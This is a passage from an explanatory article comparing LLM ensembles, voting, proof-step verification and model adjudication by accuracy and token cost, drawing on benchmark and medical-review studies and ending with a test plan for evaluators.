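| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

A single model with a limit of 1,000 tokens did about as well as the ensemble with a limit of 10,000. Splitting a small budget leaves each worker too few tokens to finish its reasoning. With a large budget, every worker has enough tokens, and the methods' scores converge. With the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ensemble scored slightly higher than the single model on one benchmark at 10,000 tokens (71.9% against 69.2%), but the margins of error overlap.

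Tran and Kiela also argue on theoretical grounds that messages between agents are derived from the original question and context, so they can't contain more information about the right answer than the context does. An ideal reader of the full context would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. But real models are not ideal readers, and when the researchers replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, a chain of agents that solved the question in steps beat the single model.

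The comparison is a limited test of this scheme. The ensemble calls its judge on every question, so it doesn't save compute by skipping the judge when votes are unanimous. The budgets are upper limits that the models didn't have to reach, and the token counts for Gemini are approximate. The questions involved no tools, so the results don't apply to evaluators that run tests or look things up.

### Proof-step verification and voting

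A careful evaluator should at least beat a strict vote that accepts the same number of questions. In November 2026, Gupta and colleagues made this comparison for a system called Theoria. One model rewrites an answer as a series of small steps, each with a justification, and other models judge every step. Theoria *certifies* the answer if every step passes within a limited number of repairs, and otherwise declines.

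A small model attempted 100 GPQA questions three times each, and 56.3% of its first attempts were right. Theoria certified 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of the certified answers were right. A simpler method had the same model answer each question eight times and accepted an answer only if all eight replies matched. This method also accepted answers to 35% of the questions.

| Method | Accepted | Right |
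|---|---|---|
| Proof-step verification | 105 of 300 attempts | 92 (87.6%) |
| Eight matching votes | 35 of 100 questions | 29 (82.9%) |

The difference is 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5. The test is too small to show whether verification is better, worse or about the same.

Theoria used an average of 44,761 output tokens and 71,628 input tokens per question, while a single answer used 5,284 and 795. Verification therefore uses as many tokens as about eight answers if only output counts, and about 19 if input counts equally. With 19 votes, no threshold accepted exactly 35% of the questions. The unanimous vote described earlier, which used the readable answers from 30 replies, accepted more questions than Theoria and was right more often (92.7%), but it used 1.57 times as many tokens.

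Many of Theoria's refusals were unrelated to any flaw in the answer. In a separate run of 100 questions, 88 finished without a technical error, and 52 of those ended because the system couldn't write a valid series of steps for the judges to read. A builder should log such failures separately from rejections, since they are a software problem and provide little evidence about the answer.

The certified answers varied in quality too. Theoria sometimes accepts a step by adding an assumption, such as a choice of physical units. Of the 54 certified answers without added assumptions, 52 were right, compared with 40 of the 51 with them. Outside models that audited the certified proofs accepted only 61% to 68% of them, so a certificate isn't strong evidence that the reasoning is sound.

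### Voting, debate and adjudication in medical reviews

*Large language model-based multiagent collaboration for abstract screening toward automated systematic reviews* (Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade, 2026) compares three methods of ranking papers for systematic reviews. A systematic review gathers all the relevant research on a medical question, and researchers may have to read tens of thousands of abstracts to find it. The models ranked 66,622 papers for 28 reviews so that people could read the most promising ones first.

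Three inexpensive models from 2024 scored each paper against the review's criteria. "Voting" averaged their scores. In the debate, each model received the others' answers and could revise its own. In the version of adjudication below, a more expensive model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, graded the three answers, and the program used the grades as weights. "Work saved" is the reduction in reading when people stop after finding 95% of the relevant papers, compared with reading in random order.

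| Method | Diagnosis reviews: work saved | Cost | Hours | Treatment reviews: work saved | Cost | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 68.0% | $44 | 202 | 60.6% | $66 | 300 |
| Debate, Claude 3 Haiku's revised answers | 54.0% | $90 | 280 | 59.9% | $133 | 415 |
| Adjudication | 59.3% | $653 | 906 | 52.5% | $960 | 1,343 |

Voting saved the most work and cost less than a fourteenth as much as adjudication. By average precision, another measure of ranking quality, adjudication was marginally better for diagnosis reviews (0.345 against 0.341) and worse for treatment reviews. The 202 hours for voting are the sum of the three models' running times, so running the models in parallel would take about 101 hours.

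The adjudicator handled every paper, so a trigger would have reduced its cost. If it had handled only a quarter of the diagnosis papers, the total would have been about $208, still nearly five times the cost of voting alone. Even the smaller number of checks would waste money if they didn't improve the result.

The adjudicator, Gemini 1.5 Pro, may also have favoured its own model family. On treatment reviews, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash ranked papers about equally well, but the adjudicator named Flash the best of the three models in 45% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 14%. Newer models might behave differently, but the same risk applies to any evaluator from the same family as one of the reasoners.

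### A short test plan

1. **Split the data.** Use separate questions for tuning and testing, as for the overturning rule. Choose the prompts, threshold and vote limit on the tuning set too, then leave all the settings alone.
2. **Run everything once.** On every test question, collect the reasoners' answers, the evaluator's verdict and the evaluator's own answer. Include questions on which the reasoners agree. Record the tokens, price and time of each call. The results for most of the baselines can then be worked out without further calls, apart from those that need extra samples or a longer attempt by one model.
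3. **Compare the methods question by question.** For each baseline, count the questions that only the scheme gets right and those that only the baseline gets right. When the baseline is the plain vote, these are the fixes and breaks. An exact binomial test shows whether the imbalance could be due to chance. If there are several runs per question, Gupta and colleagues' method is a good model. They drew random samples of the questions with replacement 20,000 times, kept all the runs of a question together, and recalculated the difference each time.
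4. **Report the trigger rate and accepted error rate together.** A low trigger rate is good only if few of the accepted answers are wrong. Give an upper bound for the error rate, and show both figures for each type of question.
5. **Calculate the cost per net fix.** Divide the extra cost over the baseline by the number of fixes minus breaks. If breaks are at least as common as fixes, the extra cost has bought nothing.

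The test set may need to be large. If the scheme fixes 4% of answers and breaks 1%, about 430 questions give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. If it fixes 6% and breaks 4%, about 2,000 questions are needed for the same chance.

In the running example, 1,000 questions lead to 256 checks, which use 1,024 more units than a plain vote of five. On the split votes, where the majority is right 80% of the time, an evaluator that is right 95% of the time makes about 38 net fixes, at 27 units each. The earlier evaluator, which is right 85% of the time, needs 20 checks, or 80 units, per net fix. If the builder would use up to 50 reasoner calls to avoid a wrong answer, only the more accurate evaluator is worth using.
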